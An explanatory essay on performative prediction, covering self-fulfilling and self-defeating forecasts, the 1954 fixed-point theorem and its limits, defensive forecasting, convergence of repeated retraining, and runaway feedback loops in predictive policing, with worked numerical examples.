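# Managing performativity: how to respond when predictions change what they predict

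## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

Performativity is the causal influence of a prediction on the thing it is about. Unlike the weather, people can respond to a forecast about them, and their response may make the forecast true or false. Economists have worried about this since the 1920s. Sociologists and philosophers of science took up the problem later, and since 2020 it has also been a field of machine learning, where a model's predictions can change the data the model receives after its release.

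The standard example is the Last National Bank, which the sociologist Merton (1948) imagined in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. It is 1932, and the bank is healthy, with plenty of liquid assets. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe it queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and by the end of the second day the bank is insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit.

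Traffic forecasts tend to go wrong in the opposite direction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that if a service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to it and traffic builds up. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crowd leaving a concert after an accident has partly blocked the main road. The navigation system recommends a small country road to everyone because it looks faster, and that road jams. The prediction is self-defeating, meaning that it fails because drivers trusted it. Merton called this type the "suicidal prophecy" but discussed it only in a footnote.

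### Which effects count

Almost any scientific result changes the world somehow, so it helps to distinguish two kinds of performativity. In *Performative Paternalism*, the philosopher Ortmann (2025) calls a model, theory or prediction *generically* performative if its release has any impact at all. It is *reflexively* performative if the impact falls on the very thing it describes and changes how well the two fit. The theory of nuclear fission was only generically performative, since it made the bomb possible but didn't change how atoms split. According to the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, the theory of option pricing was reflexively performative, because traders at the Chicago Board Options Exchange adopted it and their trading brought the market closer to what it predicted.

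The word "performativity" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used "performative" for utterances by which a speaker does something, such as "I bet you sixpence". Ortmann's *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?* uses a separate class, constitutive performativity, for statements that create their own subject, as "I resign" does. By contrast, no convention makes a bank unstable when an economist calls it unstable; depositors have to hear the statement, believe it and decide to withdraw their money. The effect is causal, and it can be large, small or absent.

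How much a forecast changes what it predicts depends on more than its content. In *Performative Power in Science*, the philosopher van Basshuysen compares his own prediction that a bank will collapse tomorrow, which would influence nobody, with the same prediction from an influential think tank backed by prominent economists. He says the effect also depends on how many people the forecast reaches, whether they accept it, and how relevant it is to them.

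A forecast cannot change an outcome if it reaches no one who can affect that outcome. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished in 1954 between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can alter the course of events. A prediction is public in this sense if someone could act on it, even if it is never published. Suppose a bank's model assigns a customer a high risk of default. Even if the customer never sees the score, the bank may charge a higher interest rate because of it, which makes repayment harder and default more likely.

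In the loan case, applicants who know that a model is scoring them may also change their payment patterns to look safer, so that the correlations the model learned from old data no longer hold. A prediction can therefore affect people's behaviour directly, as with these applicants and the drivers, or through a decision-maker, as when the bank sets a rate. Some American school districts want the second kind of effect. They predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them, and when a pupil graduates because of that help, the original prediction looks wrong.

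The two routes call for different remedies. When a prediction has its effect through a lender's decision, Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the model could instead predict the risk of default at each interest rate, which might remove the problem. They consider applicants' own strategic behaviour harder to fix. In practice, both routes often operate at once. van Basshuysen notes that people began keeping their distance during the COVID-19 pandemic before governments ordered them to.

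### Morgenstern's regress

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later co-founded game theory, argued that forecasters who try to correct for the reaction to their own forecasts would never finish correcting. He was writing about the business cycle. Once an authoritative forecast is published, firms raise or cut production in response, and the economy departs from the predicted course. A second forecast that allows for this response gives firms something new to adapt to, and so does a third. Van Basshuysen describes the result as a potentially infinite series of false predictions. Morgenstern concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible, and he thought the same problem affected predictions about society in general.

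Suppose a forecaster announces that pork will sell for 100 next year. Farmers like that price and breed more pigs, so pork sells for 60. If the forecaster had foreseen this and announced 60 instead, farmers would have bred fewer pigs and pork would have sold for 100. Correcting either forecast to match the price it led to only produces another wrong forecast, because farmers respond to the corrected one too.

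However, the argument shows only that a forecaster who keeps correcting by this method may go on being wrong, not that every possible forecast is wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in the same year, replied that some figure in between may equal the outcome it causes, so long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Morgenstern himself expected weaker effects when a forecast reaches only part of the economy or when firms only half believe it.

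Such a figure can exist without anyone reaching it, and a similar problem arises in traffic. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) presents a mathematical model in which apps update each driver's route at every junction. The network has a balanced state in which no driver would gain by switching roads. But with two parallel highways, traffic can circle around that state indefinitely, as drivers crowd onto the faster road, slow it down and switch back. The apps in this model respond to current congestion and make no forecast, so the model resembles Morgenstern's regress but doesn't test it. Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose slowing the reaction, for instance by limiting how often apps revise their advice.

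### Judging a forecast that had effects

Ordinarily one judges a forecast by waiting to see what happens. Performativity spoils this test in both directions.

A prediction can fail because people act on it. If a doctor warns a patient that an unhealthy life will end in a heart attack, and the patient reforms and never has one, nobody would call the doctor incompetent. Van Basshuysen and several co-authors have used this comparison to argue that a model's influence can be one of its merits. Ortmann points out that this argument also gives defenders of bad models an excuse that later evidence can't easily refute, because anyone whose forecast failed can say it would have come true if people had not reacted. To tell a useful warning from a bad model, one would need to know what would have happened if the prediction had not been made public.

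A forecast's coming true is not safe evidence that it was sound when it was made, because the forecast may have helped cause the outcome. Merton wrote of a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites the course of events as proof of having been right all along. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) gives two possible explanations for a pupil doing well after a teacher expected it. The expectation may have led to better teaching, which produced the result, or the pupil may have been able from the start and the teacher had simply noticed. The explanations differ on whether the pupil would have done worse if the teacher had thought the pupil mediocre. Under Biggs's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy also requires that at least some of those involved mistakenly think their belief only reflects a reality that it in fact helped to create.

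Experiments can sometimes answer the counterfactual question. Researchers have picked pupils at random and told teachers that these children had unusual promise. In a meta-analysis that Biggs cites, pupils whose teachers heard this at the beginning of the school year scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests. This shows that false expectations can fulfil themselves. How commonly they do so depends on how many false expectations teachers hold. In the evidence Biggs reviews, teachers' expectations mostly match pupils' earlier results.

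Bank runs show the same split between what can happen and what usually does. Merton could say that his bank was sound because he had invented it. For real banks one needs a way to tell a run that caused a failure from a run on a bank that was finished anyway, and Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, give a simple model of the difference. A bank holds cash C and loans L against deposits D. If withdrawals exhaust the cash, a receiver takes over and the loans lose a fraction ρ of their value. Write θ for what the loans would pay back, per unit lent, if the bank kept them. Then there are two thresholds:

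- the bank is insolvent with or without a run if θ is below (D − C)/L;
- a run cannot feed on itself if θ is at or above (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L), because depositors who stay put get all their money even from the receiver.

A self-fulfilling run is possible only between the two thresholds. For a bank with 20 in cash, 80 in loans and 90 in deposits, whose loans lose a fifth of their value in receivership, the thresholds are loan returns of 0.875 and about 1.09 per unit lent. If the loans would return exactly what the bank lent, the bank is solvent, but a run can still destroy it. Below 0.875, the bank is insolvent even without a run, so a prediction of failure is correct but not self-fulfilling.

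In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to search old American newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. Fewer than half of these runs ended in failure. Among banks in the weakest tenth by financial health, 59% of those that suffered a run failed, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom did. The nearest thing to Merton's story is a set of 53 runs on national banks that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion. About 11% of them, or roughly six, ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent.

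Six failures are few to generalise from, but they agree with earlier research on the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable. According to Biggs, that research found that the banks that failed already differed from the survivors before the panic. False alarms may still be harmful, since strong banks survived partly because people worked against the alarm: owners put in new capital, other banks lent money, and some banks suspended withdrawals while examiners checked the books. But the figures do weaken the case for assuming that a gloomy forecast caused a collapse just because it came first.

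### What a forecaster can do

Researchers in several fields have proposed ways of dealing with performativity. The main ones are these:

- Build the reaction in: estimate how people will respond and publish a figure that should hold after they have responded, a method that economists call endogenisation.
- Retrain: release the model, collect the data that arise under it, fit the model again and repeat.
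- Steer: choose the prediction for the outcome it will bring about.
- Predict per action: estimate what would follow from each step that a decision-maker could take, such as each interest rate the bank could charge.
- Change the forecaster's incentives, so that influencing the outcome earns the forecaster nothing.
- Withhold the forecast, or keep it from anyone who could act on it.

These responses are hard to rank because they serve different aims. Building the reaction into the prediction and retraining are mainly attempts to recover accuracy. Steering is usually meant to bring about a good outcome, though a forecaster who cares only about a low error rate also has a reason to steer. Giving a prediction for each possible action leaves the choice with the people who have to make it. Changing the incentives is meant to keep forecasts honest where a forecaster could profit from influencing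 events. Withholding a prediction protects the outcome but deprives the audience of information, and it may not work. Van Basshuysen, following Karl Popper, observes that other researchers can reproduce a prediction that its author has kept quiet.

The aims conflict when a bank is between the two thresholds. Either "it will fail" or "it will survive" can come true if depositors believe it, so a forecaster who wants only to be accurate has no reason to prefer either. One who wants to spare the town a bank failure will announce survival or say nothing, and Ortmann counts such deliberate silence as manipulation too. A third forecaster, who thinks the decision belongs to the depositors, would publish what is known about the loans and accept that some depositors will withdraw their money.

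## Can a published forecast allow for its own effect and still come true?

A published forecast can in principle allow for its own effect and still come true, so long as the public's reaction changes gradually as the forecast changes. In reply to Morgenstern, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved this for price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Simon proved it for election forecasts, which can win votes for the expected winner or for the underdog. Their proofs don't show how to find such a forecast or whether publishing it would do any good, and both questions have turned out to be harder.

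### The 1954 theorem

Let y be the published forecast of a number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote. The response function R gives the outcome that each forecast produces, so R(y) is the share the candidate gets after a forecast of y. The forecast comes true if y = R(y), and such a y is called a fixed point of R. R is continuous if it has no jumps, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small difference to the outcome. The theorem is that if R is continuous, it has at least one fixed point.

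For a single number the proof is short. Take the gap between outcome and forecast, g(y) = R(y) − y.

- At a forecast of 0 the gap is R(0), which is at least 0 because no outcome is lower than 0.
- At a forecast of 1 the gap is R(1) − 1, which is at most 0 because no outcome is higher than 1.
- Since R is continuous, g is too. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero equals zero somewhere along the way. At that point R(y) = y.

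Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a drawing to present the same argument. A square has forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, and its diagonal marks where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal. The original papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

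Suppose 60% of a town's residents will catch a disease this winter if nobody takes precautions. The higher the health office's forecast, the more people stay at home, so if the office forecasts a share y, the share who catch the disease is R(y) = 0.6 − 0.5y. If the office publishes 60%, only 30% catch it. If it publishes 30%, 45% catch it. If the office kept publishing the last result as its next forecast, it would go on to 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%. This is Morgenstern's series of false forecasts, although here each error is half the size of the one before. The office can skip the series by solving y = 0.6 − 0.5y, which gives y = 0.4. If it publishes 40%, then 40% of residents catch the disease.

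This is the simplest form of endogenisation. The forecast still has an effect, since a fifth of the town escapes a disease it would have caught if the office had published no forecast. Van Basshuysen argues more generally that a forecaster who looks for a fixed point is controlling the forecast's influence rather than removing it.

### When no forecast comes true

Now suppose the town does nothing about forecasts below 35%, but closes its schools and cancels public events at 35% or more, and these measures cut infections from 60% to 20%. Any forecast below 35% then leads to 60%, and any forecast of 35% or more leads to 20%, so no forecast comes true. On the drawing, the line drops from 60% to 20% at the 35% mark and passes over the diagonal without touching it.

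Only a downward jump can carry the line past the diagonal without meeting it. The line begins on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so an upward jump can't take it across in the direction it has to go. If higher forecasts never lead to lower outcomes, as with a rumour that fulfils itself, some forecast will come true however abruptly people react. If forecasts are self-defeating and people react suddenly, there may be no forecast that comes true.

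*In short* (Barrow, 1998), a letter to a newspaper for academics, objected that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Each person either votes or stays at home, but an election forecast is about the total, which in a large electorate can change almost smoothly in response to the forecast. If a slight rise in the forecast never changes more than ten votes, some forecast will be right to within ten votes.

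The objection has more force when one official decides for everyone. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, ICML 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set figure. If that attention works, a pupil just below the line may have a much better chance of graduating than one just above it. This is a downward jump like the town's, and there may be no prediction for such a pupil that matches the chance it produces.

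A philosophical critique, *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, argues that Simon's proof rests mainly on a view of society rather than on mathematics. The theorem does assume that a definite rule connects forecasts to behaviour. If residents learn that the health office adjusts its figures for their reaction, they may start reacting differently, and the forecast of 40% may then no longer come true. If the new rule is continuous, the theorem still applies to it, but the office has to work out a new forecast.

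A result from within economics also limits the theorem's reach. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's problem in a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even for otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

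### When several forecasts come true

The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be more. Suppose again that a run could destroy a solvent bank, and that the bank has a 2% chance of failing after any forecast below 50% and a 98% chance after any forecast of 50% or more, because such a forecast starts a run. Either 2% or 98% would then be a correct forecast.

Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes cannot settle which one to publish. Over many such banks, about 2% would fail after the first forecast and about 98% after the second. A common measure of error, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counting failure as 1 and survival as 0), would average 0.0196 in both cases. The errors are equal only because of the numbers chosen here. If the fixed points were 10% and 99%, the second would have the lower expected error, and a forecaster trying to minimise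 that error would have a reason to publish the 99% forecast. It would prefer that forecast because the outcome is more certain, regardless of what the depositors stand to lose.

If depositors differ in how easily they panic, R may climb steeply without a jump. It then crosses the diagonal a third time, near the middle. A forecast of about 50% would also be correct, and would leave the bank with a roughly even chance of survival.

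*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) connects these cases to two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect others to take it. In the model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not. A private forecaster has to guess which way the crowd will go, while a public forecaster can determine it by announcing a forecast, for as long as people trust the forecasts.

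### Finding the fixed point

In the town, the correct private prediction is 60%. The health office could know that figure exactly and still be unable to work out that it should publish 40%, because it would also need to know how strongly residents will react. This suggests that Grunberg and Modigliani were too optimistic in concluding that the major difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction.

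Palacio-Vera's criticism of the 1954 papers is that the forecaster has to know the whole of R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so may never find the fixed point even if it exists. Suppose that only half the town trusts the health office, so the reaction is half as strong and R(y) = 0.6 − 0.25y. An office that assumes full trust publishes 40%, and 50% of residents catch the disease. A forecast of 48% would have come true. A wrong forecast may also have lasting effects. As Palacio-Vera recounts, the economist Rothschild studied a market for a farm product in 1964 and found that the price could settle into equilibrium if the public forecast was perfect, but never did if the forecast was imperfect.

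In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each error, and a group with a significant share of hermits settles at a stable equilibrium. A forecaster who can privately predict that equilibrium can also publish the forecast and still be right, without knowing how many people will listen. But this depends on behaviour settling down, and in Bianchin and Pasqualetti's routing model traffic could keep cycling for ever.

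The office could find a fixed point of a continuous R by trial and error. It would publish 50%, see whether the outcome was higher or lower, and next time publish the midpoint of whichever half must contain a fixed point. Ten trials would narrow the range to about a tenth of a percentage point. But each trial would require a new epidemic, and residents would have to react the same way every time.

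Firms may sometimes allow for the effects of their own expectations without help from a forecaster. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that firms' expectations are, on average, essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. If the theory did much better than the firms, someone could profit by speculating on it or selling forecasts until the firms' expectations caught up. Pork farmers would then expect roughly the price that their own breeding decisions lead to. Muth wrote that a public prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense would have no substantial effect unless it drew on inside information. Economists later applied this hypothesis of rational expectations to whole economies. The hypothesis offers little help to the health office, which publishes a forecast because residents know less about the disease than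 it does.

### Accuracy on average

Perdomo used tools from machine learning to avoid both obstacles in the 1954 problem. The forecaster doesn't need to know the response function, and the function may jump. But the method needs a long series of cases and uses a weaker definition of "accurate".

A forecaster makes predictions about many people, such as pupils or patients. Each prediction may influence the person's outcome in any way, but not the information it was based on, such as the person's age or past grades. Perdomo requires the errors to average out to nearly zero on a chosen set of tests, but doesn't require each prediction p to equal the outcome it produces. A test is a function c that weights each case according to the person's features x and the prediction p. The forecaster passes if, for every test in the set, the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) is within a small margin of zero,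 where y is now the actual outcome.

A single test that weights all cases equally requires only that the average prediction match the average outcome. Other tests can pick out a group of people, or predictions of a certain size. If there is a test for every combination of group and prediction size, the forecaster must be calibrated within each group. For example, of the girls it gives a 70% chance of graduating, about 70% must graduate.

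The method for passing such tests is a form of defensive forecasting, which Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, describe as deriving predictions by correcting past mistakes. The algorithm that Perdomo uses as his main example works as follows:

- For each new person, it considers every possible prediction p and adds up its past errors (outcome minus prediction), weighting most heavily the cases that most resemble this one.
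- If the weighted total is zero or positive at p = 1, past outcomes have tended to exceed the predictions, and the algorithm publishes 1. Otherwise, if the total is zero or negative at p = 0, it publishes 0.
- If neither holds, the total changes sign between 0 and 1. The algorithm finds a prediction at which the past errors cancel and publishes that.

Whatever happens to this person, the new error doesn't reinforce the old ones, so the average error shrinks. The last step relies on the intermediate value theorem, as the 1954 proof does for a single number. But here the forecaster's record of errors must be continuous, which the forecaster can ensure because it designs that function. The public's reaction need not be continuous. After n people, the forecaster has n slightly different prediction rules, and for each later person it picks one at random.

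Suppose there are many towns like the one with the sudden reaction, and the office publishes 34.9% in three out of eight and 35% in the rest. Infections are 60% in the first group and 20% in the second, which averages to 35%, almost exactly the average forecast. Yet the office is wrong in every town, by about 25 percentage points in the first group and 15 in the second. A test that could distinguish 34.9% from 35% would detect these errors, but the algorithm passes only tests whose weights change continuously with the prediction, and these treat the two figures as practically the same.

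The method also needs a lot of data. For ten tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's formula guarantees an average error of no more than about 12 percentage points after 10,000 published predictions, and about 1.2 points after a million. These are worst-case limits, so the algorithm may do better. Even so, the method suits a school system or a hospital but is no use for a single epidemic.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harder the problem can be without the weaker standard. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produced would leave it unchanged, which is the equivalent of a fixed point for a model with many adjustable parameters. Repeated retraining finds a stable model if the feedback is weak. Once the feedback is even slightly too strong for that, finding a model that is stable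 to high precision is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, which computer scientists think can't be done efficiently. Any method that refits the model to the data can need exponentially many refits. This doesn't contradict Perdomo, who lets the forecaster mix many rules at random and limits the feedback to outcomes, whereas Anagnostides and colleagues require one fixed model and allow the feedback to alter all of the data.

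### Whether the accurate forecast is worth publishing

Perdomo also shows that a forecaster can pass these tests and be nearly useless. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher, so no single forecast comes true. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a figure just above it passes every continuous test, but the event then happens about half the time, and the expected squared error is about 0.25, roughly the worst that any forecast could do. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, with an expected squared error of 0.01.

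The forecaster's own records wouldn't reveal the missed opportunity, because no other forecast would have done noticeably better on the coin tosses that the 50% forecasts produced. The error falls only if someone publishes 0% and the world changes in response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such situations to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer outcomes as well as match them. But low error alone doesn't determine which outcome to steer toward. In the same example, a forecast of 100% makes the event happen 99% of the time and has the same squared error as a forecast of 0%. If the event is a pupil dropping out of school, the 100% forecast does the pupil great harm. Reaching a fixed point doesn't show insight either. As with Merton's prophet, a 98% forecast for the bank can come true even if the forecaster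 knows nothing about the bank's loans.

In the first version of the town, the only accurate forecast is 40%, and 40% of residents catch the disease. A false forecast of 60% would reduce that to 30%, and an absurd one of 100% would reduce it to 10%, if people kept believing it. In the second version, a forecast of 35% is wrong by 15 points, but it saves two-fifths of the town from catching the disease, compared with a forecast of 34%. It also leads the schools to close. The equation y = R(y) doesn't account for the harm done by the disease or by the measures taken to avoid it.

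## Does retraining on new data solve the problem?

Retraining can produce a model that fits the data its own use creates, but only if the data respond weakly enough to the model. If they respond too strongly, each new model can overcorrect for the last, or successive models can keep moving further in one direction. Even a model that stops changing when retrained may be wrong about the world, because its predictions helped produce the data it fits.

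Organisations like retraining because it requires little knowledge. A bank can retrain its model on recent data without knowing why those data changed. The health office in the earlier example, by contrast, had to know how residents would react before it could work out that it should publish 40%.

### From one forecast to a whole model

For a model that scores many people, researchers replace the response function with a distribution map, which gives the data that would arise after each possible model was released. The symbol θ stands for the numbers that define a model, such as the weights that a bank's formula gives to income and past defaults. D(θ) is the mix of applicants and outcomes that the bank would see if it used θ. It reflects both applicants who change their payment patterns and borrowers who default because of a high interest rate. In the standard version, the data don't depend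 on which models were released earlier, so releasing the same model twice produces the same data both times.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced this framework and used it to study retraining, which they call repeated risk minimisation:

- Release a model θ₀ and collect data from D(θ₀).
- Find the model θ₁ that has the lowest average error on those data.
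- Release θ₁, collect data from D(θ₁), and repeat.

Retraining leaves a performatively stable model unchanged, because that model already has the lowest error of all available models on the data it produced. A different model might have produced data that were easier to predict, so a stable model may not be performatively optimal, which means having the lowest performative risk.

### Three schools

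Suppose a school forecasts each pupil's chance of passing an exam. Let x be +1 for pupils who passed last year and −1 for those who failed. The forecast is 1/2 + tx, and retraining adjusts the single parameter t. The true chance of passing is 1/2 + 0.1x + e·t·x, where t is the value in use and e is the strength of the feedback. Without feedback, 60% of the pupils who passed last year and 40% of those who failed would pass.

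If the school measures error by the squared difference between forecast and result, the best forecast is the true chance. After using t for a year, it will therefore replace it with 0.1 + e·t. Starting from t = 0, three schools with different values of e would get these results:

| Retraining | e = 0.2 | e = −1.2 | e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.22 |
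| 3 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.364 |
| 4 | 0.1248 | −0.049 | 0.537 |

With e = 0.2, teachers give slightly better lessons to pupils with high forecasts. The parameter approaches 0.125, and each retraining cuts the remaining distance to a fifth of what it was. At 0.125 the school forecasts 62.5% for one group and 37.5% for the other, and both forecasts match the results.

With e = −1.2, the school moves so much extra teaching to pupils with low forecasts that they overtake the others. A stable value exists at about 0.045, but each retraining lands on the other side of it and 1.2 times as far away. The thirteenth retraining would produce a forecast of 103%. If forecasts and chances are limited to between 0 and 100%, the school eventually predicts each year that everyone in one group will pass and everyone in the other will fail, and the opposite happens.

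With e = 1.2, high forecasts help pupils so much that t keeps rising until it reaches the same limits. The school then predicts that everyone who passed last year will pass again and everyone who failed will fail again. Both predictions come true, although the groups began with 60% and 40% chances of passing.

The example is adapted from one by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. In their version, t stays between 0 and 1 and the feedback is weaker than in the last two schools.

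### When retraining converges

The general theorem depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The measure of distance is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the error curve bends. If the curve is a steep-sided bowl, its lowest point hardly moves when the data change a little. In a shallow bowl the lowest point can move a long way.
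- Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the error curve changes when the parameters or the data change. A smaller β means a smoother curve.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

To see why, take two models a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the error curve by at most βεd. The slope is zero at the best model for the first data set, so at that model the slope for the second data set is at most βεd. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the best model for the second data set is at most βεd/γ away. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting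 point, and further retraining leaves that model unchanged.

In the schools, each round of retraining multiplies the distance by the size of e. The distance falls below 1% of its original size after three rounds if this factor is 0.2, and after 44 rounds if it is 0.9.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may not converge. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give a case in which the error curve is a straight line. The best model then always lies at one end of the allowed range, and retraining can move the model back and forth between the two ends forever, however weak the feedback. Sudden reactions, such as the town closing its schools at a forecast of 35%, can also mean that retraining has no stable point.

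A model's designer chooses how to measure error and so has some control over γ and β. One remedy is to add a penalty for large parameters, which makes the bowl steeper. If the school with e = −1.2 adds a penalty of t², each retrained value is half what it would have been. The parameter goes to 0.05, 0.02 and 0.038, and settles at about 0.031. The school gives up some accuracy for this stability, since it then forecasts that 53% of last year's successful pupils will pass, and 56% do.

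The same school could instead move only halfway towards each newly fitted value. It would get 0.05, 0.045 and 0.0455. The last is almost exactly the stable value, where its forecasts would be accurate. This resembles Bianchin and Pasqualetti's proposal to slow down routing apps. Smaller steps help the school because it had been overshooting. With e = 1.2, the values would still run away, only later. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues proved in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) that once ε reaches γ/β, no schedule of step sizes guarantees convergence in every case.

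Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also tested retraining in a simulation of credit scoring. They took records of 18,357 real borrowers and assumed that each would alter three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers could alter their features only slightly, and failed to settle when they could alter them a lot. It also settled in some cases that did not meet the theorem's condition, so the condition can be stricter than necessary. Simulated reactions like these are typical of the field. Kehrenberg and colleagues reported in their 2026 survey that they knew of no data set that recorded how a real population responded to a range of different models.

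### When to release the next model

An organisation that receives data one case at a time can release an updated model after every case, or collect many cases under the current model first. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call these greedy and lazy deployment. A greedy traffic app would release an updated model after each trip, whereas a lazy one would collect data for several days, in different weather, before releasing an update.

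Both methods converge to the stable model under the condition in the theorem, but greedy deployment needs fewer cases and more releases than lazy deployment. To reach an expected squared distance of 0.0001 from the stable model, greedy deployment needs about 10,000 cases and 10,000 releases, ignoring constant factors. One lazy schedule, in which the number of cases collected for each release grows with the square of the number of releases so far, needs about a million cases but only 100 releases. Each release takes work, since engineers have to install it and users have to adapt to it.

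In simulations, greedy deployment did better than lazy deployment when feedback was weak, because the data hardly changed from one model to the next. Lazy deployment did better when feedback was strong, and much better in the credit simulation at a sensitivity far beyond the theorem's limit.

Even a few rounds of retraining may be impractical for a lender, because it can take years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Meanwhile, the lender is using a model it knows to be out of date. Kehrenberg and colleagues conclude that repeated retraining is practical only where data are easy to obtain, such as when the organisation can simulate people's reactions. But an organisation that can do that already knows how people react to its predictions, and retraining was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

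### When effects build up

People often react to a model gradually. Applicants learn over several years what a bank rewards, and listeners' tastes depend on everything a music platform has recommended to them. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) therefore replaces the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next data depend on both the current model and the previous data.

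Suppose that in the school with e = −1.2 only half the classes respond to each new forecast, while results in the other half repeat last year's overall pattern. If t starts at 0.1, the value that fits the school's original data, retraining changes it to 0.04, then 0.046, then 0.0454. The slow response prevents the overshooting, just as smaller steps did. In the school with e = 0.2, the same delay just slows progress, since t goes from 0.1 to 0.11 and 0.116 instead of 0.12 and 0.124.

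In this setting, retraining has to reach a stable pair, which consists of a model that is best for the current data and data that no longer change while that model stays in use. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj proved that retraining converges to a unique stable pair under conditions like those of the original theorem, provided that the next data also do not depend too strongly on the previous data. A bank that checks its model too early may see low error only because its customers have just begun to adapt.

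Researchers have since relaxed the assumptions in several ways:

- **Data that depend on the whole past.** *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend in any way on all the models released so far. It asks only for a stable sequence of models, meaning that no single fixed model would have had a lower error on the data that the sequence produced.
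- **Neural networks.** The original theorem requires the error to be strongly convex in the model's parameters, which is rarely true of neural networks. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version by Mofakhami and co-authors that puts the conditions on the model's outputs instead, where they are much easier to meet. Other work drops convexity and shows only that retraining reaches a point where small adjustments would bring little improvement.
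- **Several organisations.** If each bank has its own customers but those customers also react to other banks' models, retraining by all the banks can still converge. Where the banks share one population, researchers have also found conditions that lead to chaotic behaviour.

These results make convergence plausible in more settings, but the resulting model may be accurate only on the data it helped to produce, as research on policing shows.

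### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Police officers can discover crime only where they go. A program that sends them to areas with many recorded crimes therefore affects the next set of records, even if it has no effect on crime. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this with an urn of red and black balls, which stand for two areas that share one officer. Each day, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is the program's estimate of the red area's share of crime.

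If both areas have the same crime rate, the estimate settles at a random value, with odds that depend on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Retraining on more data does not correct the estimate to show that the areas are alike.

If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to the red area and 11% of visits to the black area, patrols in proportion to crime would go to the black area 52% of the time. Instead, the share tends to 100%. Each visit to the black area adds slightly more recorded crime on average, which leads to more visits and therefore more records. Once nearly all patrols go there, nearly all new records come from there too, so retraining confirms the allocation. The program then correctly predicts where the police will record crime, even though it is wrong about where crime happens.

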